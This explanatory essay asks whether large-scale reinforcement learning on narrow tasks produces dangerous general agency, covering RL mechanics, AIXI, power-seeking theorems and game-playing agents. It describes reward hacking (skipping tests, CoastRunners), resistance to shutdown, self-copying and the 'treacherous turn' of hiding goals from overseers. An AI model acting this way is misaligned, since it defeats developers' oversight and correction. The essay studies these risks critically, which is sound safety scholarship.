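# Does scaling reinforcement learning on narrow tasks produce dangerous general agency?

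## What the question asks, and how reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, and a training program adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have used RL to build programs that play chess and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to make language models (the systems behind chatbots) better at mathematics, programming and office work. These tasks are narrow in that each has a fixed setting and a specified measure of success. Researchers disagree about what large amounts of RL on many such tasks will produce. Some expect more useful tools, while others expect general agency, meaning the ability and tendency to pursue goals over many steps and in many kinds of situation, including ones that training never contained. Those who expect general agency think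 such a system could do serious harm.

Training adjusts the policy, a rule that uses what the system observes to assign a probability to each available action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The environment is the setting in which the policy acts, including the available tools and the scoring method. An episode is one run through a task from start to finish. The reward is the score, and the grader is whatever assigns it, which can be a program, a learned model or a person. In chess, the policy picks moves, an episode is one game, and the obvious grader gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

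The same scheme applies to language models. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a typical coding task. The environment is a code repository with tools to edit and run the code, the prompt asks the model to fix a bug, and the grader checks that a set of tests passes. In another environment, a replica of the Airbnb website, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates. When a program can check the answer in this way, researchers call the training RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

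The question matters now because the leading developers train this way on a large scale. According to Barber and Denain, this began with maths and coding problems for OpenAI's model o1 and has since spread to spreadsheets, expense reports and customer databases. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2025 that the developer Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each to make, and one estimate is that a developer then spends about $2,400 on computing power to train with each one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, that every frontier laboratory is scaling up RL. Each task is narrow, but the collections of tasks are much less so, and part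 of the debate is how far "narrow" still describes the training as a whole.

### One update, worked by hand

The RL methods that developers apply to language models mostly belong to the policy-gradient family, and a very small case shows how they work. Suppose a policy has two actions, A and B, and the grader pays 1 for A and 0 for B. The policy stores one number for each action, a preference, written h(A) and h(B). It turns the preferences into probabilities by the rule

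p(A) = e^h(A) / (e^h(A) + e^h(B)).

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The system draws an action at random with these probabilities. Say it draws A and receives reward 1. The training program then makes two changes:

- h(A) goes up by learning rate × reward × (1 − p(A))
- h(B) goes down by learning rate × reward × p(B)

Engineers choose the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. In this example it is 1, far larger than anyone would use on a real network. Then h(A) rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and h(B) falls by the same amount. The new probability of A is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or 0.731, which leaves 0.269 for B. If the system draws A again, the same calculation raises the probability of A to 0.823. If it had drawn B at the start, the reward of 0 would have made both changes 0, and the probabilities would have stayed at 0.5.

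Practical versions subtract a baseline, often the average reward, before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.5, action A counts as +0.5 and action B as −0.5, and one step raises A's probability to 0.622 whichever action the system drew. Some methods for language models get their baseline by having the model attempt the same task many times and comparing the attempts. As Barber and Denain explain, the model then learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, because every attempt gets the same reward. RL of this kind strengthens behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally, and several of their interviewees wanted tasks that the model gets right in at least 2 or 3 per cent of attempts, or once in 64 or 128.

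Real networks differ from the toy policy in two ways. First, an episode for a language model can contain thousands of actions, since each fragment of text counts as one, and it often receives only a single grade at the end. The simplest methods apply that grade to every action, so a successful episode strengthens its wasted steps along with its good ones. Second, actions in a neural network share weights. Changing h(A) in the toy policy affects only one choice, but a change that makes one answer likelier in a network also alters what the policy does on other inputs, including some that never appeared in training. When training on one task affects behaviour or skill in another, researchers call the effect transfer. The update rule doesn't determine how wide transfer will be, so it can only be found by experiment.

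### Reward as a signal and reward as something wanted

In the calculation above, the training program uses reward as a multiplier, and the policy need never observe it. If we switch off the grader after the second update, the policy will still choose A with probability 0.823. The arithmetic doesn't require the policy to represent reward, let alone want more of it.

Textbooks blur two roles of reward when they describe the agent's goal as maximising it. People expect reward both to provide update signals and to be what the agent tries to achieve, and de Font Reaulx separates these expectations in philosophy slides from 2026. Reward provides update signals by construction, but the claim that a trained network tries to achieve reward needs separate evidence about that network.

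The update can't supply that evidence, because it depends on what the policy did, not on why. One policy might pick A because it is on the left, and another because it predicts that the grader will reward A. Both get a reward of 1, so training strengthens both. Højmark and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The policy that predicts the grader would be an example of reward-seeking, which means choosing actions based on what one believes the grader rewards, regardless of what users or developers want.

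Reward hacking, which is easily confused with reward-seeking, means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave the example of a model that is supposed to fix a bug but instead looks for the existing fix in later versions of the code. Robustness against such tricks was the quality interviewees most consistently wanted in an environment, even though models had become less prone to them over the previous year. A model can hack without being a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues mention the habit of marking difficult tests as "skip", which a model could pick up and repeat without any reasoning about graders. An observed hack is therefore good evidence that the grader is flawed, but only weak evidence of what the model is trying to achieve.

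Flawed graders are common partly because people find it hard to write down what they want. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy distinguish terminal goals, which are ends in themselves, from instrumental goals, which are means to an end, and observe that reward functions often mix the two. A designer who rewards a chess program for capturing pieces, which is a means to winning, may get a program that captures pieces but loses games. In the debate about dangerous AI, "instrumental goal" usually refers to something more broadly useful, such as money, computing power or staying switched on. These would help a system achieve many different goals, so it might come to pursue them even if no grader ever rewarded it for doing so.

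### Four links

For RL on narrow tasks to produce dangerous general agency, four things would have to be true:

1. Skill on narrow tasks becomes general skill.
2. General skill comes with goals that persist across situations.
3. Those goals conflict with what people want.
4. The system can act on them harmfully.

The split resembles one in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which names three factors that would allow AI systems to escape human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. The report's "propensity" covers both persistence and conflict. Keeping these separate is useful because evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. For example, a system could hold steadily to a goal that everybody shares, while a system with no steady goal could still frequently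 annoy its users.

The last item depends on people as much as on training. Bengio and colleagues point to how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A model that can create new cloud servers has opportunities to cause harm that a customer-service chatbot with the same weights lacks. The chain leaves out a shorter route to harm, in which a person instructs a capable system to do damage. That route requires general skill and access, but the system doesn't need goals of its own.

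Most of the confusion is about the second item, because "having goals" can mean two things. A system may be able to pursue whatever goal the context supplies, or it may have one goal that it pursues in every context. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines the first meaning precisely. It describes a general agent as a goal-conditioned policy, one that receives a goal as part of its input, that performs within a set amount of the best possible across a large range of simple goals. It then proves that any such agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. This result concerns competence, since an agent could fully meet the definition and have no preference among the goals people give it.

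Two papers describe current AI systems as largely lacking persistent goals. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), which proposes a way to judge whether an AI system keeps a stable identity, defines goal persistence as the ability to sustain objectives through disturbances in a conversation until the system completes or revises them, or they expire. It concludes that language models mostly lack this ability and take their objectives afresh from the latest prompt. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and extends it to systems that plan and use tools, because they also depend on outside instructions. Both papers offer conceptual frameworks, so their conclusions are weaker evidence than measurements would be. They also treat the lack of persistence as a shortcoming, and developers who want models to finish longer tasks have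 good reason to correct it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Its experiment placed a language model in a two-dimensional grid with obstacles and a target square. The researchers compared the model's moves with the best possible ones, then decoded its internal activity and found a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the target. The moves broadly agreed with the map. This is decent evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but the task supplied the goal. To find a goal that a model keeps across tasks, researchers would have to vary the tasks and instructions and look for what stays the same, especially when the instructions conflict with it.

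Supplied goals can't always be clearly distinguished from fixed ones either. A reward-seeking model would write one kind of program for one grader and the opposite kind for another, so its behaviour would look entirely driven by context even though it was pursuing the same goal, reward, each time.

### What "gradual" and "leap" can mean

People who ask whether dangerous agency would arrive gradually or suddenly may mean any of three things. One is whether measured capability, as scored on some test, climbs steadily from model to model or jumps. The answer depends on the test and on how many intermediate models were measured.

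A system's dispositions are what it tends to do with the abilities it has. A model might go from admitting failure to faking success between two checkpoints (saved copies from different moments of training) while its skill scores barely change. Dispositions can also change slowly but be noticed suddenly, if they show only in situations that the tests left out.

The remaining sense concerns consequences. Smooth improvement can produce an abrupt result because some harms become possible only above a threshold. For example, a system that copies itself to new computers to avoid shutdown would need to obtain computing power, pass identity checks, move its own weights and keep running, and failure at any one of these steps would stop it. Bengio and colleagues cite tests in which models from 2024 and 2025 did well at obtaining computing power and unevenly at the other steps. For a system with similarly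 uneven abilities, a modest gain at the weakest step could make self-copying possible, even if every test score had improved smoothly.

A program that went from amateur to world champion at a board game overnight would have made a leap in capability, but hardly anything outside the game would change. A steady rise in capability over six months is gradual, but it may still be too fast for a regulator to follow. A threshold is also of limited use as a warning if nobody can tell when a system is approaching it. Bengio and colleagues caution that even where experts agree on a threshold, capabilities may interact in ways they don't yet understand, which makes it difficult to tell when a system has crossed it.

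## 2000 to 2021: why an ideal reward maximiser would be dangerous

Researchers developed the theoretical case for expecting dangerous agency well before anyone trained language models with large-scale RL. They reasoned about ideal agents, which always take the best available action. An ideal agent's goal is part of its definition, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. The most general such agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

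### AIXI

Hutter's agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. If the agent knew exactly how the environment worked, its best policy would be the one that collected the most reward over its lifetime. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extends this to unknown environments by averaging over every environment that a computer program could produce. AIXI follows the policy p with the largest value of

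Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m).

- q is a program that plays the part of the environment. It takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards.
- ℓ(q) is the length of that program in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. Each extra bit halves the weight.
- r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m is the total reward that policy p would collect from program q over a lifetime of m cycles.
- Σ_q adds up the results for all such programs.

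The weights favour simple explanations and come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this theory and the theory of optimal decisions over time as AIXI's two foundations. In Solomonoff's theory, a string of data has a probability of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

AIXI learns by discarding programs that conflict with its observations. Suppose only two programs remain, with lengths of 10 and 13 bits. The 10-bit program predicts that button A will keep giving a reward of 1 for ever. The 13-bit program predicts that the reward will move to button B in the next cycle and stay there. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of eight to one, so AIXI presses A. If A gives no reward, AIXI discards the 10-bit program and presses B from then on. The toy policy in the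 previous section would have needed a series of updates to make the same switch.

Nobody can build AIXI, because the sum it relies on can't be computed. The sum has infinitely many terms, and some of the programs run forever without producing an output. No general method can identify all of those programs in advance. Hutter therefore also defined a version that considers only programs up to length l and allows each a time t. It outperforms any other agent under the same limits, but its computation time grows as t × 2^l. For programs of just 100 bits, that is more than 10^30 times t.

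Nobody could run AIXI, but it influenced how people thought about general intelligence. Hutter argued that most, if not all, known aspects of intelligence amount to maximising some utility function (a numerical score for how good an outcome is). Playing games, predicting sequences and learning from examples are then all special cases of collecting reward. On this view, the most general agent is the best reward maximiser, and improving an RL system means moving it closer to AIXI.

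That identity comes from the definition, not from any finding about trained systems. AIXI receives reward as an input, predicts it and plans to get more of it. A policy network trained by the update rule in the previous section does not have to do any of these things. The difference matters for safety because Hutter expected humans to supply the reward and so dictate what is good. An agent that maximised its reward input would have a reason to take control of that input if it could, whatever task the humans intended.

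### The argument from instrumental goals

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that an AI system could be dangerous even if its goal isn't reward. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

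Omohundro's argument starts from a chess robot that chooses whichever actions will best achieve its goal. Better software would help in every future game, so the robot has a reason to improve its own code. A faulty change that altered the goal would do damage in every future game, so it also has a reason to state the goal explicitly and protect it. The robot can't play chess if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. Extra computing power and energy would improve its play, and a goal that concerns only chess gives it no reason not to take them from people. Omohundro concluded that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, even without malice or a fear of death.

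Omohundro also distinguished goals about the world from goals about a measurement. A robot built to maximise the count of won games stored in its register could increase the count and stop playing. A robot that values actual wins would gain nothing from changing the count. AIXI resembles the first robot, since it maximises an incoming signal. Both robots would still have reasons to stay switched on, the first to protect its register and the second to keep playing.

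Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the argument in its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A very capable system might care only about calculating digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the broadly useful instrumental goals mentioned in the previous section, even if their final goals differ widely. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. More intelligent agents are more likely to notice that these goals are useful.

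Together the theses imply that a system could threaten people without having a hostile goal. The argument mainly supports the third of the four links in the previous section, that a system's goals will conflict with what people want. A system whose goal is to calculate pi would compete with people for matter and energy, and people might switch it off. However, the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't establish how easy any particular goal would be to build in.

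Bostrom qualifies the second thesis too. Survival helps an agent achieve its goal only if that goal extends some way into the future. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any single copy. Resources may not be worth acquiring if they are difficult to gather and use, and powerful rivals may already own them. But even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck its count, provided it didn't have to give up anything else it valued.

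The strength of the second thesis also depends on what it means for something to help with a goal. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of "promoting" a goal, and examines whether existing philosophical accounts can supply one. For example, owning a power station might raise a chess robot's chance of winning its next game by one in a billion, but such a small increase hardly shows that the robot would go to the trouble of seizing a power station.

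A more basic objection is that chess programs don't represent power stations at all. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers gave it. The program compares board positions, and being unplugged is not one of them. More computing power lets it search more positions, but they are all still chess positions.

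This is a good objection to Omohundro's choice of example. An ordinary chess program lacks the model of the world that the argument assumes, and running it faster will not provide one. The essay already mentions a possible reply, that someone could extend the search space. The objection is much weaker against a system that plans using knowledge of computers, electricity and people, because such a system can represent its own shutdown. Whether Omohundro's argument applies to a system therefore depends on what the system models and can act on, which a label such as "chess player" doesn't establish.

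### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, explains why a system whose goals conflict with its developers' might behave well at first. If it revealed its goals while it was weak, its developers could change it or shut it down, and either would leave those goals unfulfilled. Cooperation therefore serves it best until nobody can stop it. Then it acts on its own goals without warning, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

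In Bostrom's story, people learn from years of experience with cars, robots and military drones that smarter machines are safer, because the early accidents come from the machines' poor judgement. A research group then tests a far more general system in a sealed environment. It cooperates more as its intelligence grows, so the researchers release it. The rule that smarter is safer was correct for every system they had seen, but it fails once a system can plan around its overseers.

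A turn need not involve a long-standing plan. Bostrom imagines a system with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Later, still pursuing the same goal, it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. In another example, a system does not mind being shut down because it expects its successor to have a similar goal. It might even malfunction in some reassuring way, so that engineers trust the next design more than they should.

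The argument affects how much anyone can learn from tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is treacherous. If a treacherous system would pass every test as reliably as a safe one, the estimate stays at 10 per cent after a pass. No amount of good behaviour could then reassure anyone, which many readers find hard to accept. But perfect concealment is a strong assumption. If a treacherous system had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing each test, five passes would cut the estimate to about 0.3 per cent. Developers could therefore learn a lot from systems that have a reason to hide something but aren't yet good at hiding it, if they get to observe any.

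### The power-seeking theorem

Critics suspected that people making these arguments were merely projecting human ambition onto machines. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Oregon State University, and several co-authors set out to replace intuition with proof. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) studies Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of RL tasks. Each model lists the possible states of the world, the available actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The researchers hold these fixed, vary the rewards, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

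Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single end state, A. The right door leads to a corridor, from which the agent can go on to one of three other end states, B, C or D. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the reward in the corridor doesn't matter. We draw a reward for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so an optimal agent goes right in three quarters of cases, even though none of the reward functions specifically rewards having options or power.

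The result doesn't depend on random draws. Any four different rewards, say 9, 6, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders. The 9 lands on A in six of them and behind the right door in 18. When Turner and colleagues say "most", they mean most of the ways to shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states. Their main theorem is that the larger set of long-run options contains the best option in at least as many shuffles as the smaller set does, if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one.

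They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward that an optimal agent could get from a given state. If rewards in the example are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, state A scores 1/2, the average of one draw, and the corridor scores 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. Going right is therefore usually optimal and also gains more power.

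The same pattern applies to shutdown. If A stands for "switched off", avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions because it is one end state among many. The paper applies this to Pac-Man, where a ghost on the left would end the game at once. Staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes open, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids the ghost, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score.

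The proof assumes that the policy is optimal, the number of states is finite, and the agent can observe the state fully. The environment must also have the right symmetry, with the larger set of outcomes containing a copy of the smaller. Finally, counting shuffles treats them all as equally relevant, but designers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this last point, but suggest that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to specify. They also say that they don't yet formally understand when an agent's pursuit of power would take power away from others.

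These assumptions limit what the theorem can show about a trained network. If a designer gives A a reward of 10 and everything else 0, the optimal policy will go left. The theorem allows this because it counts reward functions and doesn't predict which one a developer will use. Its conclusions also apply only to the states in the model. If a model of chess contains only board positions, the theorem applies only to options on the board. A real network also isn't optimal, and its behaviour outside training depends on transfer, which the theorem leaves out.

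### Retargetable decision-makers

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the optimality requirement. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable, roughly, if changing the setting can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. More precisely, suppose every setting that leads to the smaller set has n rearrangements that lead to the larger set, with no rearrangement counted twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

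They illustrate this with a Pac-Man who can meet a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An agent that picks the highest value chooses the ghost in two of them and a fruit in the other four. A procedure that always picks the ghost, whatever the values, is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it. But the result does apply to a procedure that ignores the values and picks at random, since it chooses a fruit two-thirds of the time. "Tends to seek power" is therefore a weaker description than it sounds, because it can apply to a system with no goal.

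The extension is more informative about training when the procedure is the whole training process and its setting is the reward function. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps to collect treasure. DQN, an early deep RL method, explored too poorly to leave the first room. No choice of rewards for the items could make it leave, so it was not retargetable in this respect. If a method that can reach nearby rooms stays in the first room for a valuable key, swapping the key's reward with that of a sword in another room will send it out to get the sword. Go-Explore, a later method that explores much more widely, should be more retargetable still.

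From this they conjectured that better RL methods will generally be more retargetable, because people value methods that can train agents for many tasks. They expected sufficiently advanced training to produce agents that seek power in the real world. In 2022 they thought this danger was absent only because RL agents could not yet learn such complicated sequences of actions. Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026 have since made it possible to check that judgement.

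The step from the theorem to this forecast is informal, and Turner and Tadepalli label part of it as speculation. They suppose that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals represented inside its network, and that different rewards would produce different goals. They also list cases in which their results give no cause for concern: the system's goals may match human interests, its decisions may not be retargetable, or they may be retargetable only over immediate actions and not final outcomes. A network that has learned a fixed habit, such as running to the right, could fit the last case, because a different reward would have taught it a different habit even if it does not plan towards any outcome.

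Turner later became a sharp critic of using these theorems as evidence about trained systems. In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner argued that reward shapes a network but does not necessarily become the network's goal. Turner has since written that the paper on optimal policies makes the mistake of treating reward as the goal, that the paper on retargetability does so to a lesser degree, and that optimal policies are a misleading starting point for thinking about AI safety. The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical on broader grounds. *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much such theorems show about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe and raises five challenges to the leading ones.

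Neither criticism makes the proofs wrong. Turner still considers the work on retargetability informative about decision-makers that choose actions for the sake of their outcomes. AIXI and Omohundro's chess robot are such decision-makers by definition. The theorems assume that an agent chooses actions this way, so applying them to a trained network requires showing that the network does.

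## 2013 to 2022: game-playing agents whose skill stayed inside the game

The first powerful trained networks that researchers could compare with this theory played games. In 2013 DeepMind, a London AI company, used RL to train deep neural networks (those with several layers of weights) to play Atari 2600 video games. Over the next few years DeepMind and OpenAI trained networks that beat the best humans or programs at much harder games. Most of these networks started with random weights and learned from reward alone, so they are fairly clean evidence of what RL on a narrow task produces by itself.

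### Atari, with a new network for each game

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN, the method that later failed to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Unlike the toy policy in the first section, which stored a preference for each action, DQN estimates how much reward will follow from each action, giving later rewards less weight. After a move, the training program compares that estimate with a better-informed target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If a move earns 1 point, the network's estimate for the best next action is 2, and the discount is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the network's estimate for the original move was 2, the program adjusts the weights to bring it closer to 2.8.

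The network received the last four screen images and produced one estimate for each joystick action. The system usually took the action with the highest estimate, but for most of training it chose at random a tenth of the time to keep trying new actions. Mnih and colleagues trained on seven games for 10 million frames, using the same network design and settings for all of them. The system beat all earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three.

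The design worked across games, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, reports that a network trained on one Atari game could not play another well. This is probably because each network learned what predicts points in its own game, and little of that holds in another. Differences in format can't be the main reason, since all the games supply the same kind of screen image and use much the same joystick.

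### AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and hide-and-seek

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with the rules and random play. From a position, its network estimates a probability for each move and the final result. Before each training move, a search guided by the network simulates 800 continuations, and the moves it favours are usually better than those the network rates highest without search. The training program adjusts the network to better match the search's move probabilities and predict the game's result. The improved network then guides the next search.

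In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 specialised chips to generate self-play games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. They then tested the trained systems in 100-game matches against a leading program for each game.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
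|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy could not have played Go because it could only choose from a list of 4,672 possible chess moves. Its search also relied on the rules of chess as a perfect simulator of what each move would do. The rapid rise of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, may have implied something about sudden progress, but the general part of AlphaZero was its training method, which people had to run again for every game.

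Agents' skill stayed inside the game even when training used more computing power. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that one training run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019 and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, or roughly 7 × 10^22 operations. The system beat the world champions in a best-of-three match and 99.4 per cent of the human players it met in a public online event. The trained policy could observe and act only in Dota 2.

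*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, published by Bowen Baker and colleagues in 2019, described more inventive agents that OpenAI had trained to play hide-and-seek. Two teams played in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders earned reward while they were out of sight, seekers earned it when they could see a hider, and neither team earned anything for touching the objects. Over many millions of rounds, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place first. Eventually the seekers began to climb onto boxes and ride them to the shelter, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed.

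Competition in hide-and-seek produced tool use that nobody had planned, which is some evidence that a simple reward can lead to complicated behaviour. But this training helped only modestly on other tasks. When Baker and colleagues trained the same agents on five new tasks in the simulator, the agents' experience of hide-and-seek gave them an advantage on three.

### The boat that didn't finish the race

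The best-known case of reward hacking also comes from a game, the boat race CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described it in a 2016 blog post, "Faulty reward functions in the wild". Most people would assume the aim of the game is to finish first, but players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

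The agent did what the score rewarded, and the designers had assumed that the score measured racing. This behaviour is not unique to RL. Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier project that evolved a separate network for each Atari game, and some of those networks exploited design flaws in the games. Any method that searches hard for a high score can find such flaws.

The CoastRunners agent behaved in a way its designers didn't want, but it had no skill outside the game and no opportunity to do damage there. The case supports the worry that rewards are hard to specify, though it provides very little evidence about whether a system would pursue any goal outside the game.

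### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaZero, argued with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton that the narrowness of RL agents was temporary. Their hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Hutter had built a similar idea into the definition of AIXI. The 2021 paper goes further on learning, suggesting that a good enough RL agent in a rich enough environment would acquire these abilities by itself.

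Silver and co-authors give the example of a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. To do well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to store them and remember the places. It may even need to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. Nobody has to specify perception, planning, memory or social intelligence as separate goals, because a squirrel in a complicated forest needs all of these abilities to avoid hunger. On this view, the surroundings matter more than the exact reward, and even a reward for collecting pebbles could produce intelligence if collecting them were hard enough. Silver and co-authors offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take. They say it depends on the environment, the learning method and whatever the agent starts with.

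In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and co-authors replied that a scalar reward, which is a single number, can't account for some aspects of intelligence, because people and animals balance several objectives. If a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel and −5 for each collision, its designer has fixed the exchange rate in advance at five parcels per collision. A robot that learned about parcels and collisions separately could change its behaviour as soon as somebody decided that collisions mattered more. Vamplew and co-authors also thought that maximising a single number carried an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour, even where it did produce intelligence.

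Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that any agent must eventually choose one action, so it has to combine its objectives somehow. This reply supports the claim about intelligence better than the claim about safety, because it leaves open who decides how much weight each objective gets and whether they can revise those weights.

Another difficulty is that the hypothesis relies mostly on the environment, rather than the reward, to explain general ability. AlphaZero had a clear reward and a very effective learning method, yet it learned nothing about the world because winning at Go doesn't require it. If Silver and co-authors are right, agents should become more general when their environments demand more, a prediction DeepMind was already testing.

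### Training on many tasks

DeepMind's XLand is a three-dimensional world that generates its own tasks. An agent might have to hold a black cube, or keep yellow cubes away from black spheres, on terrain that ranges from flat to many-layered. *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, an essay on two DeepMind papers from January 2023, describes a second version that adds simple rules for how objects react when they come near each other. A black sphere and a purple cube, for example, might be replaced by other objects. Some of these rules are hidden from the agent, so it has to experiment.

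DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on tasks from a pool of up to 25 billion, choosing ones that were hard but not impossible for the agent at that stage. It then froze the agent's weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks, letting it remember earlier attempts at the same task. The agent got more than 80 per cent of the possible score on 40 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt, and on 72 per cent after 13 attempts. On 30 further hand-designed tasks, it generally learned at least as fast as humans, though it never learned a few that humans could do, such as one that required using one object to move another.

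This was an advance on the Atari networks, which couldn't play a new game. The variety of training tasks seems to have been an important part of the reason. Larger networks gained more when the pool held 25 billion tasks than when it held 200 million. When DeepMind trained agents only on games in a flat room, larger networks did worse than smaller ones. But all the test tasks took place inside XLand, with the same physics and the same kinds of object, so the results show only that the agent's skill transferred to new tasks in a familiar world.

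DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, covered more kinds of task. One network with 1.2 billion weights played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It was trained on 604 tasks and reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. However, Gato learned by imitating recorded examples, many of which came from RL agents that had each mastered a single task. It shows that one network can hold many skills, but it is poor evidence that RL would produce such a network. Earlier training helped Gato learn several new tasks from some extra demonstrations, but not the Atari game Boxing.

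### CoinRun and the wrong goal

Systems that can cope with new situations may competently pursue the wrong goal, a problem the Atari networks never raised. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first clear demonstrations, including the coin-collecting agent from the first section.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to test how well agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left and must pass obstacles and monsters to reach the coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

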